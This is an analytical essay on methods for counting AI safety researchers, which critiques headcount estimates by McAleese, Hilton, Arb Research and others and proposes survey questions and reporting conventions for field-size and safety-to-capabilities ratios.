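Leech's figure of about 110 safety researchers came from a 2019 review by the forum writer Larks. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* describes the review as an exhaustive round-up of safety work connected with effective altruism, with about 50 paper-sized pieces of work. The review didn't cover MIRI's private research. The 110 had all published that year, so the count would include someone who had helped with a single paper but miss a researcher halfway through a two-year project.

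Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is a newer and much larger example. The reviewers relied on public information and say they concentrated on papers and blog posts, leaving out private documents and posts on chat servers. They tried to include early-stage ideas but say they mostly found "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper on. They also say they aren't specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry.

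Each entry includes a "theory of change", which explains how the research is supposed to help. For example, research on using weak models to supervise stronger ones is meant to keep systems aligned as they become more capable. This format suits researchers thinking about advanced AI. A team that measures bias in hiring software could also write a theory of change, but it would probably describe fairer hiring, which doesn't fit easily into a list of ways to control powerful systems.

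Unlike most reviewers, Arb Research also estimates staff numbers. The *Shallow Review* estimates that between 2 and 20 full-time equivalents work on weak-to-strong supervision. The range shows how uncertain the estimate is, but it makes a total hard to calculate. If 30 agendas had the same range, the arithmetic midpoint of 11 would give a total of 330, while the geometric midpoint, √(2 × 20) ≈ 6.3, would give about 190. The geometric midpoint is more suitable if the reviewers set the limits by multiplying and dividing their best guess by the same factor, but readers can't tell whether they did.

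Counting the names in the *Shallow Review*'s entries would be worse. David D. Baek appears under both weak-to-strong supervision and pragmatic interpretability, which uses simple interpretability tools to solve specific safety problems. The pragmatic interpretability list also includes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom is likely to work full time on interpretability experiments. The *Shallow Review* calls these lists "some names", so it doesn't claim that they are complete or that everyone on them works on the agenda full time.

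Arb Research lists the safety team's share of all staff at five large AI companies, with figures from "<1%" to "<5%". These are upper limits, so they can't be multiplied by the size of the workforce to get a headcount. They seem broadly consistent with Glass.ai's result of about 3.4% across four companies, but Glass.ai used a wide definition of safety work and Arb Research may have used a narrower one.

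Reviewers also tend to list the work they know. In *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI acknowledges that the list is probably biased towards familiar areas. The list includes RLHF, which trains models using people's ratings, under teaching models human-aligned objectives. By contrast, Arb Research describes the goal of weak-to-strong supervision as finding techniques that work better than RLHF on very capable models. Anyone using the CHAI researcher's list to count company staff would have to decide whether to count everyone who trains chatbots with human ratings.

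Expert ratings can make the choice of agendas less personal, but they still depend on what the experts are asked. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranks research areas by promise, multiplying ratings of importance and tractability from specialists in AI reliability and security. It defines these terms by how far $10 million of funding could reduce severe harms. The researchers acknowledge that this disadvantages research that might have a large effect but is unlikely to produce usable results within two years. The ranking may be a sensible guide to spending $10 million, but a headcount that excluded the low-ranking areas would leave out people doing slow theoretical work on the same risks.

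### Labels people choose for themselves

Researchers can list their fields of interest publicly on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, which makes it possible to count them without a survey. In 2022, McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* recorded about 45 profiles with the label "AI governance". Only about 8 of these people worked outside the organisations already on his list.

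So at most 37 people at the listed organisations used the label. McAleese estimated that those organisations had 76 non-technical researchers, so if he was right, about half of them didn't use it. Some probably had no Google Scholar profile, since people who write policy briefings have less use for one than professors do. Others may have preferred a label such as "international relations" or "technology policy".

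More people can also adopt a label without doing any more of the work it describes. Suppose a foundation announces grants for AI governance, and 50 law professors who already write about automated decisions add the phrase to their profiles. The number of profiles with the phrase rises from 45 to 95, although nobody has started a new project. Some of the professors may later change their research to fit the grants. That would be real growth, but it would show up in their papers and not in the number of profiles.

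Posting on the Alignment Forum is a more demanding way for people to identify themselves, because they have to write something. Even so, Leech knew only 37 of the 94 people who had posted by 2020 to be working full time. Most authors also post very little. In 2022 McAleese fitted Lotka's law, a formula for how unevenly authors publish, to six months of posts:

authors with *x* posts = 80 / *x*^2.3.

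This gives about 80 authors with one post, 16 with two and 6 with three. On this curve, about 70% of authors posted only once in the six months, so requiring at least two posts would remove most of the list, including hobbyists but also full-time researchers who mainly publish elsewhere.

Others work on safety nearly full time without calling it that, as the CHAI researcher who criticised McAleese's list pointed out. Participants in *Big Picture AI Safety* suggested possible reasons when asked about the community's mistakes. Some thought the community was too insular, and some thought it had put people off by promoting strange or extreme views. A researcher who shares those impressions may be happy to work on deceptive models but not to be called an AI safety researcher. A narrow public definition could make this more common, as Krueger feared.

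### A survey that gives both counts

A survey can avoid much of this trouble by asking about time and purpose before it mentions AI safety. Four questions would be enough for a basic version:

1. "In the past 12 months, what percentage of a full-time working year did you spend on work whose main purpose was to prevent or reduce harm from AI? Include harm of any kind, from discrimination and loss of privacy to accidents, weapons and loss of control."
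2. "What percentage of a full-time working year did you spend on work whose main purpose was to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects? Include only time you also included in your previous answer."
3. "How did you divide this time between research or engineering, policy, advocacy, grantmaking, support work and training for the field?"
4. "Do you describe your work as AI safety?"

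The wording names extinction because words like "catastrophic" don't reliably separate existential risk from other harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Even assuming practical precautions, the experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. These included weapons and cyberattacks, but also environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Someone who studies AI's effect on jobs could therefore reasonably say she works on a catastrophic risk.

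An invented group of five people shows how the answers produce different counts. The percentages are shares of a full-time year.

| Person | Preventing any harm from AI | Of which existential risk | Calls it AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment researcher | 100% | 100% | yes |
| Fairness professor | 50% | 0% | no |
| Red-teamer at an AI company | 80% | 20% | yes |
| Engineer testing driverless cars | 60% | 0% | no |
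| Language model researcher | 50% | 50% | no |
| Headcount | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Full-time equivalents | 3.4 | 1.7 | not applicable |

Asking only whether people work on AI safety would have found two of the five. It would have missed the language model researcher, who spends half her time on existential risk, but included the red-teamer, who spends a fifth of his time on it. With answers to the question about types of work, someone could also apply Hilton's rules by removing support staff and trainees, or keep them to count everyone the field employs.

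These questions measure purpose, so they would miss useful work that people do for other reasons. A survey could easily ask whether respondents' other work might reduce existential risk, but the answers would be hard to trust. An engineer who has never thought about deceptive AI can't easily judge whether her method would help detect it. It would be better to ask respondents what they work on and have specialists assess a sample of the answers.

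People may also exaggerate the share of time they spend on a cause they admire or one their funder supports. Asking for hours in a recent, typical week might reduce this, but it would work better for people with steady jobs than for those on short projects. The results depend on who receives the survey, too. A survey sent only to people who attend AI safety events would find few fairness professors, and one sent only to conference authors would find few lobbyists. Researchers should therefore send it to several lists and record which list each respondent came from.

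## Combining estimates and comparing counts across years

Nobody seems to have run a survey of that kind, so anyone who wants a total has to work from existing counts. They can average several estimates, compare a new count with an old one, or divide the number of safety workers by the size of a larger group. Each method can go wrong if the counts follow different rules.

### How Hilton got from three estimates to 400

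For 80,000 Hours, Hilton combined three estimates of direct work on existential risk from AI: one based on AI Watch, one on Leech's model of the academic contribution, and one on McAleese's 2022 list. For each, he estimated technical work separately from governance and strategy.

| Basis of the estimate | Technical FTE (90% interval) | Governance FTE (90% interval) | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
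| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) | 347 |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) | 680 |
| McAleese, adapted | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) | 348 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 419 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so the technical figure is ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312. Adding the governance figure gives 419, which Hilton reported as around 400, with about three quarters of it in technical work.

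A geometric mean suits guesses that could be wrong by a multiple. If one person guesses 100 and another 1,000, the ordinary average is 550, which is 5.5 times the lower guess but more than half the higher one. The geometric mean, 316, differs from both guesses by the same factor. The choice matters little in Hilton's case, since ordinary averages would have given a total of 458.

Hilton combined the intervals by assuming each estimate was roughly lognormal, meaning its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. This would give a range of about 150 to 1,080 if all the errors went in the same direction, and roughly 260 to 700 if they were unrelated. His published interval of 200 to 1,000 falls between these two ranges in width, which seems reasonable because the estimates share some but not all of their information.

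The interval also covers uncertainty about definitions. Hilton wrote that his uncertainty included whether he had made the right judgement calls, across a range of plausible definitions of direct work on existential risk. Two people who disagree about whether to count a security engineer could therefore both get totals inside the interval. But it excludes the 800 people in complementary roles and researchers who work on other harms. It also doesn't separate uncertainty about definitions from uncertainty caused by poor data. Choosing a definition would remove the first kind, while better data would reduce only the second.

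### What an average of different counts measures

Suppose two people estimate the number of guests at a party, one at 40 and the other at 50. Averaging their estimates makes sense because both were trying to count the same people. If the second person had included the caterers, the average would not be an estimate of either the number of guests or the number of people in the building.

Hilton tried to avoid this problem by adjusting Leech's share of relevant academic work to fit his own definition, adding a similar estimate for academics outside computer science, and moving some of McAleese's organisations between categories. All three estimates then nominally measured the same thing.

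In practice the three estimates still covered different people. AI Watch and McAleese's list mostly find people connected with known organisations or with the Alignment Forum, while the estimate based on Leech's model also includes a share of academic computer science in general. That is probably why its technical figure is more than twice either of the others. The total is about 339 using only AI Watch and McAleese's list, and 680 using only the adapted Leech model. The combined estimate of 419 is a compromise between leaving those academics out and including them.

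A compromise figure can still help a reader who only wants to know whether the field has hundreds of workers or tens of thousands. It is harder to build on, because nobody could list the 419 people or check whether one of them had left, and adding a new organisation to the total would mean redoing all three estimates.

The change from 300 to 400 shows how much the academic estimate mattered. Hilton spent three to four hours on the older figure and put about two thirds of it, or 200 people, in technical work. Three quarters of the newer figure, or 300 people, are in technical work, so the whole increase was in that category, where the academic estimate is by far the highest. The interval also became narrower; McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* records the old one as 100 to 1,500.

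McAleese's own total for 2022 was 363, which he also rounded to 400. His list was one of Hilton's three sources, so the agreement between their totals is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. AI Watch also covers many of the same organisations as McAleese's list, so two of the three estimates may omit the same organisations.

### Where McAleese's growth came from

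Comparing McAleese's two published lists shows where the increase between them came from. The rows for 2022 add up to 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers. The corrected rows for 2025, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, add up to 604 and 489 full-time posts. The combined total rose from 363 to 1,093, an increase of 730 posts.

| Source of the change | Technical | Non-technical | Both |
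| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| organisations on the list in both years | +26 | +90 | +116 |
| organisations founded since 2023 | +238 | +195 | +433 |
| older organisations, new to the list | +143 | +128 | +271 |
| "other" rows, dropped in 2025 | −80 | −10 | −90 |
| Total | +327 | +403 | +730 |

The technical organisations in the table's first row had a net gain of only 26 posts, the same as the increase at Apart Research, which went from 4 to 30. Anthropic gained 25 and Google DeepMind 10, but losses elsewhere offset these gains. Three technical groups with 28 researchers in 2022 had closed, and McAleese reduced his figure for CHAI by 15.

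New organisations account for 59% of the rise. The largest are the British AI Security Institute (75 posts across the two lists), the European AI Office (50), METR (31) and Goodfire (29). McAleese couldn't have counted these in 2022, so they are the best evidence of real growth. But a few of the founding dates are misleading. The non-technical list gives MIRI's as 2024, when it changed from research to advocacy.

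The 271 posts at older organisations are harder to interpret. MATS, the Stanford Center for AI Safety and the Ada Lovelace Institute all existed in 2022, but McAleese either didn't know about their safety work then or didn't count it. Some of these organisations have surely grown since. Some of their people may already have been counted in the 2022 "other" row, which included MATS participants and students writing theses on AI safety.

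One way to limit the effect of coverage is to assume that every older organisation already had its 2025 staff in 2022. Without the "other" rows, the organisations on the 2022 lists had 273 researchers, so the corrected total for 2022 is 273 + 271 = 544. The comparable total for 2025 is 1,093, because it has no "other" row either. On this assumption, the field doubled in three years instead of tripling, and 181 of the 730 extra posts, or 25%, came from wider coverage.

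### Changes in the rules between the two lists

McAleese also seems to have counted more generously in 2025. The count for the Leverhulme Centre rose from 4 to 25, and judging by a comment from one of its staff under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the 2022 rules would probably have excluded 19 of the 25.

In 2022, readers pressed McAleese to count only staff who focused on safety. One argued that his non-technical total should be about 55, not 93. He lowered or deleted several rows, but he also added some and raised his figures for OpenAI and DeepMind, which brought the total to 86. Readers of the 2025 post mostly pointed out organisations he had missed, so the two lists were corrected in different ways.

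The type of work counted also changed. The 2022 post defined non-technical work as research on governance, policy and the field itself. The 2025 list has separate categories for advocacy, whistleblower support and a watchdog. Organisations in these categories listed as founded since 2023 have 52 positions. The European AI Office's 50 positions are also doubtful under the 2022 definition, since many of its staff enforce rules and don't do research.

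| Excluded from the rise, cumulatively | Rise left | Share of the 730 removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 730 | 0% |
| wider coverage of older organisations | 549 | 25% |
| Leverhulme staff who don't work on safety | 530 | 27% |
| new advocacy, watchdog and whistleblower groups | 478 | 35% |
| the European AI Office | 428 | 41% |

Between a quarter and two fifths of the rise could come from wider coverage and looser rules. The lower end is a high estimate of the effect of coverage alone, because it assumes that none of the older organisations grew. After all these deductions, the total still rises by 79%, from 544 to 972. The field clearly grew, but the annual rate could be anywhere from about 21% to the 44% implied by the raw totals.

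These deductions don't correct for the 2025 search being more thorough. McAleese used an AI research tool and had data from MATS that year, so he probably found small new groups that his 2022 methods would have missed. The table counts them all as growth. The error is probably modest, because the largest new organisations are too well known to overlook.

As further evidence of growth in governance, McAleese notes that the number of Google Scholar profiles with the label "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025. That is more than a sixfold increase, while the number of posts at the non-technical organisations on both lists only slightly more than doubled, from 76 to 166. The post counts are probably the better guide to growth, since labels are easy to adopt.

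### The revised figures for earlier years

The reader who suspected an undercount of 50 to 100% was looking at a graph of the field's size in earlier years. McAleese's revised estimate for 2016 is more than 100 technical researchers, up from fewer than 50 in his old graph.

Besides adding organisations, McAleese had simplified his model of past staff numbers. In the old model, each organisation grew steadily from about one researcher to its present size, while in the new one it has its present size from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind had 30 safety positions in 2025, so the new model also counts 30 in 2010. Another reader remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI in 2015. McAleese's graph showed about 50, and he agreed that this was too high.

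The new model overstates past totals and so understates growth. It gives Apart Research 30 posts in 2022, but McAleese counted 4 at the time. Adding up every technical organisation founded in 2022 or earlier, including the three that later closed, gives 386 posts for 2022. Growth from 386 to 604 is 56% over three years, compared with 118% from the 277 he counted.

McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff comes from a curve fitted to this series. It mostly measures how often people start new organisations, because existing ones never grow in the model. Growth from 277 to 604 is about 30% a year, but the coverage problem affects that comparison. Neither rate is reliable for predicting the size of the field.

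The same problem affects McAleese's check of an old forecast. The 2022 model predicted 484 technical posts for 2025, and he compared this with a "true value" of 604, an error of about 20%. The 604 includes older organisations that the 2022 model left out. Subtracting their 143 posts and adding the 80 people in the "other" row gives 541, which reduces the error to about 11%.

A reader also thought the curve might be flattening in 2025. McAleese replied that it was only September. His technical list has 131 positions at organisations founded in 2023, 83 at those founded in 2024 and 24 at those founded in 2025. Part of that decline is surely because the year was incomplete and because groups of two or three people are hard to find in their first months. A later count should revise the 2025 figure before anyone concludes that growth has slowed.

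### Safety workers compared with capabilities researchers

Many people quote the number of safety workers as a ratio to the number of people making AI more capable. In 2022 Benjamin Todd responded on Twitter to the claim that the field was already full, writing that AI safety had about 10 groups of about 10 researchers, or 100 people, against more than 100,000 working on capabilities. His figures imply 1,000 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher.

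He later commented on McAleese's post that he had written the thread off the top of his head and had missed the last year of growth. By then he was using an estimate of 300 technical safety researchers, which he thought was more likely too high than too low. Using 300 lowers the ratio to 333 to 1, a change that comes from the revised estimate rather than from anyone changing jobs.

McAleese objected to the other half of the ratio, the 100,000 capabilities researchers. He thought the number was far lower because he would only count people who push the state of the art forward. He still thought they almost certainly outnumbered safety researchers, but he gave no figure.

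*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) uses too broad a count of capabilities researchers. It notes that 30,000 people attended ICML in 2021 and guesses that at least 100,000 researchers work on machine learning or AI in total. It then counts all 100,000 as capabilities researchers and compares them with 300 working on alignment, a ratio of about 300 to 1.

Such a total includes people who use machine learning to read X-rays, predict crop yields or measure discrimination, few of whom bring AGI any closer. It also includes people who work on robustness or interpretability but aren't part of the dedicated safety community. Because they are not among the 300, they count as capabilities researchers in the ratio.

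Suppose there are 100,000 AI researchers, of whom 10,000 work on making the most advanced models more capable and 3,000 do safety work in a broad sense, including 300 who work full time on existential risk. Only the 10,000 and the 3,000 are invented.

| Safety workers counted | Per safety worker, all AI researchers | Per safety worker, those advancing the frontier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 on existential risk | 333 | 33 |
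| 3,000 on safety in a broad sense | 33 | 3.3 |

The ratio of capabilities staff to safety staff is 33 to 1 whether both are counted by a strict rule or both by a broad one. Counting safety strictly and capabilities broadly raises it tenfold, to 333 to 1. Doing the reverse makes safety look ten times better staffed than it is. The two matching ratios are equal only because of the numbers chosen, but counting safety strictly and capabilities broadly would exaggerate the gap with any realistic numbers.

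The 100,000 figure can instead be used to estimate how many people could switch to safety. *Nobody's on the ball* partly uses it this way, arguing that the size of the machine learning community is a reason for optimism if safety can attract its best researchers. Comparing the effort going into each side requires a much smaller number.

### Ratios within companies

Comparing people within one company avoids some of these problems, but the result still depends on who counts as a safety researcher. The same essay put about 7 researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, out of about 400 employees, a ratio of 57 to 1. McAleese had counted 20 technical safety researchers at OpenAI a few months earlier, which gives a ratio of 20 to 1. Both ratios use all employees, including recruiters and lawyers, and the essay notes that OpenAI had fewer than 400 researchers.

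Glass.ai's count for Olson's column, as reprinted by Mint, gives roughly 28 other employees for each safety worker across four companies. The count includes bug bounty participants among the safety workers and salespeople among the other employees, so it can't show whether safety researchers at those companies have become more or less outnumbered since *Nobody's on the ball* appeared.

Publications can distort the comparison in the other direction. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke classified 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by title. The safety share rose at OpenAI and fell markedly at Anthropic.

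A commenter objected that the companies publish little of their work on making frontier models more capable, but are often willing to publish safety research. If a company had 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects, and published all of its safety projects and a quarter of its capabilities projects, safety would make up half of its publications but only a fifth of its research. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its chatbots, which lowers safety's share of its publications.

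Another commenter noticed that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. That could explain part of the fall, particularly if Anthropic has moved more of its safety posts there over time. Finke suggested that staff working on products such as Claude Code might have become more vocal.

### Comparing growth rates and other projects

Ratios can also mislead when they compare growth. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40% a year, faster than McAleese's 21% for technical safety staff. If capabilities research grew by 35% a year and safety staff by 21%, the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers would double in a little over six years. But the 21% comes from the model in which organisations never grow. If safety staff grew by the 30% implied by the two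 staff lists, the ratio would take about 18 years to double.

McAleese preferred to compare AI safety with large past technical projects. Using estimates from ChatGPT with web search, he put the Human Genome Project at about 3,000 researchers, the ITER fusion experiment at about 2,000 engineers and scientists, and the CERN laboratory at about 3,000 researchers on site. He concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem.

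These figures also depend on who is counted. ITER has about 5,000 full-time posts if everyone is included, and CERN has about 15,000 collaborators. CERN is either 5 or 25 times as large as McAleese's count of 604 technical posts, depending on whether its collaborators are included. Another reader made a similar objection to comparing AI safety with official statistics on green jobs, most of which aren't research jobs.

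### How to report a count

A published total should come with enough information for someone else to repeat it. For the technical half of McAleese's 2025 list, this might be:

In September 2025, 66 organisations had about 604 full-time positions in technical AI safety, defined as research on risks from AGI, including misuse. The total leaves out people at other organisations and, at companies, anyone outside full-time safety and interpretability teams.

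These four sentences give the date, the unit, the harms covered, the rule for which jobs count and the source. Including these details would have prevented some of the confusion described above, such as the comparison of 1,100 full-time posts at named organisations with a 2022 figure that included people outside them. Anyone who combines estimates should print each one beside the average, as Hilton did, so that readers can drop the ones that don't fit their definition.

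No single definition will satisfy everyone, so it helps to publish several totals, each containing the one before. In a June 2026 dispute, for example, Nguyen and Barnett (2026) claimed in *PSA* that almost nobody was working on alignment, by which they meant aligning superintelligent systems. They classed evaluations, control, policy and much else as indirect work, but said they weren't calling that work a mistake. In the discussion under *PSA*, a researcher replied that probably a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work, counting work on techniques for current models that might also help with more powerful ones.

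Both claims can be true, because they use different definitions. The categories in McAleese's 2025 list allow a rough set of nested totals, all with the same date and unit:

| What the total includes | Full-time posts |
| --- | --- |
| agent foundations and other theoretical research | 12 |
| all technical safety work at listed organisations | 604 |
| the above, plus non-technical research, forecasting and governance | 1,008 |
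| the above, plus advocacy, watchdogs and whistleblower support | 1,093 |
| the above, plus people outside the listed organisations | not estimated |

Agent foundations is theoretical research on how an intelligent agent reasons and pursues goals. The first row only approximates Nguyen and Barnett's definition, since some work on aligning superintelligence falls under other categories. But the table shows how one person can say "almost nobody" and another "over a thousand" about the same list. Someone using a broader definition of safety could add rows for company safeguards teams and AI ethics.

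When updating a count, the most useful step is to apply the old rules once more before changing them. Suppose a count finds 200 researchers in 2025 and 300 in 2028, and the person counting then adds advocates, bringing the 2028 total to 450. The number of researchers grew by 50%. The 450 starts a new series, because comparing it with the 200 would make the growth look like 125%.

If an organisation first found in 2028 already existed in 2025, it belongs in the counts for both years, with the staff it had in each. Archived team pages often show earlier staff numbers, but asking the organisation is usually quicker. If neither works, a range from zero to its present size reflects the uncertainty better than assuming it never grew.

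A ratio of safety to capabilities work needs the same information for both numbers. Someone who counts only full-time work on existential risk should count only full-time work on frontier capabilities, and should put people who do both in a separate group or divide their time between the two.
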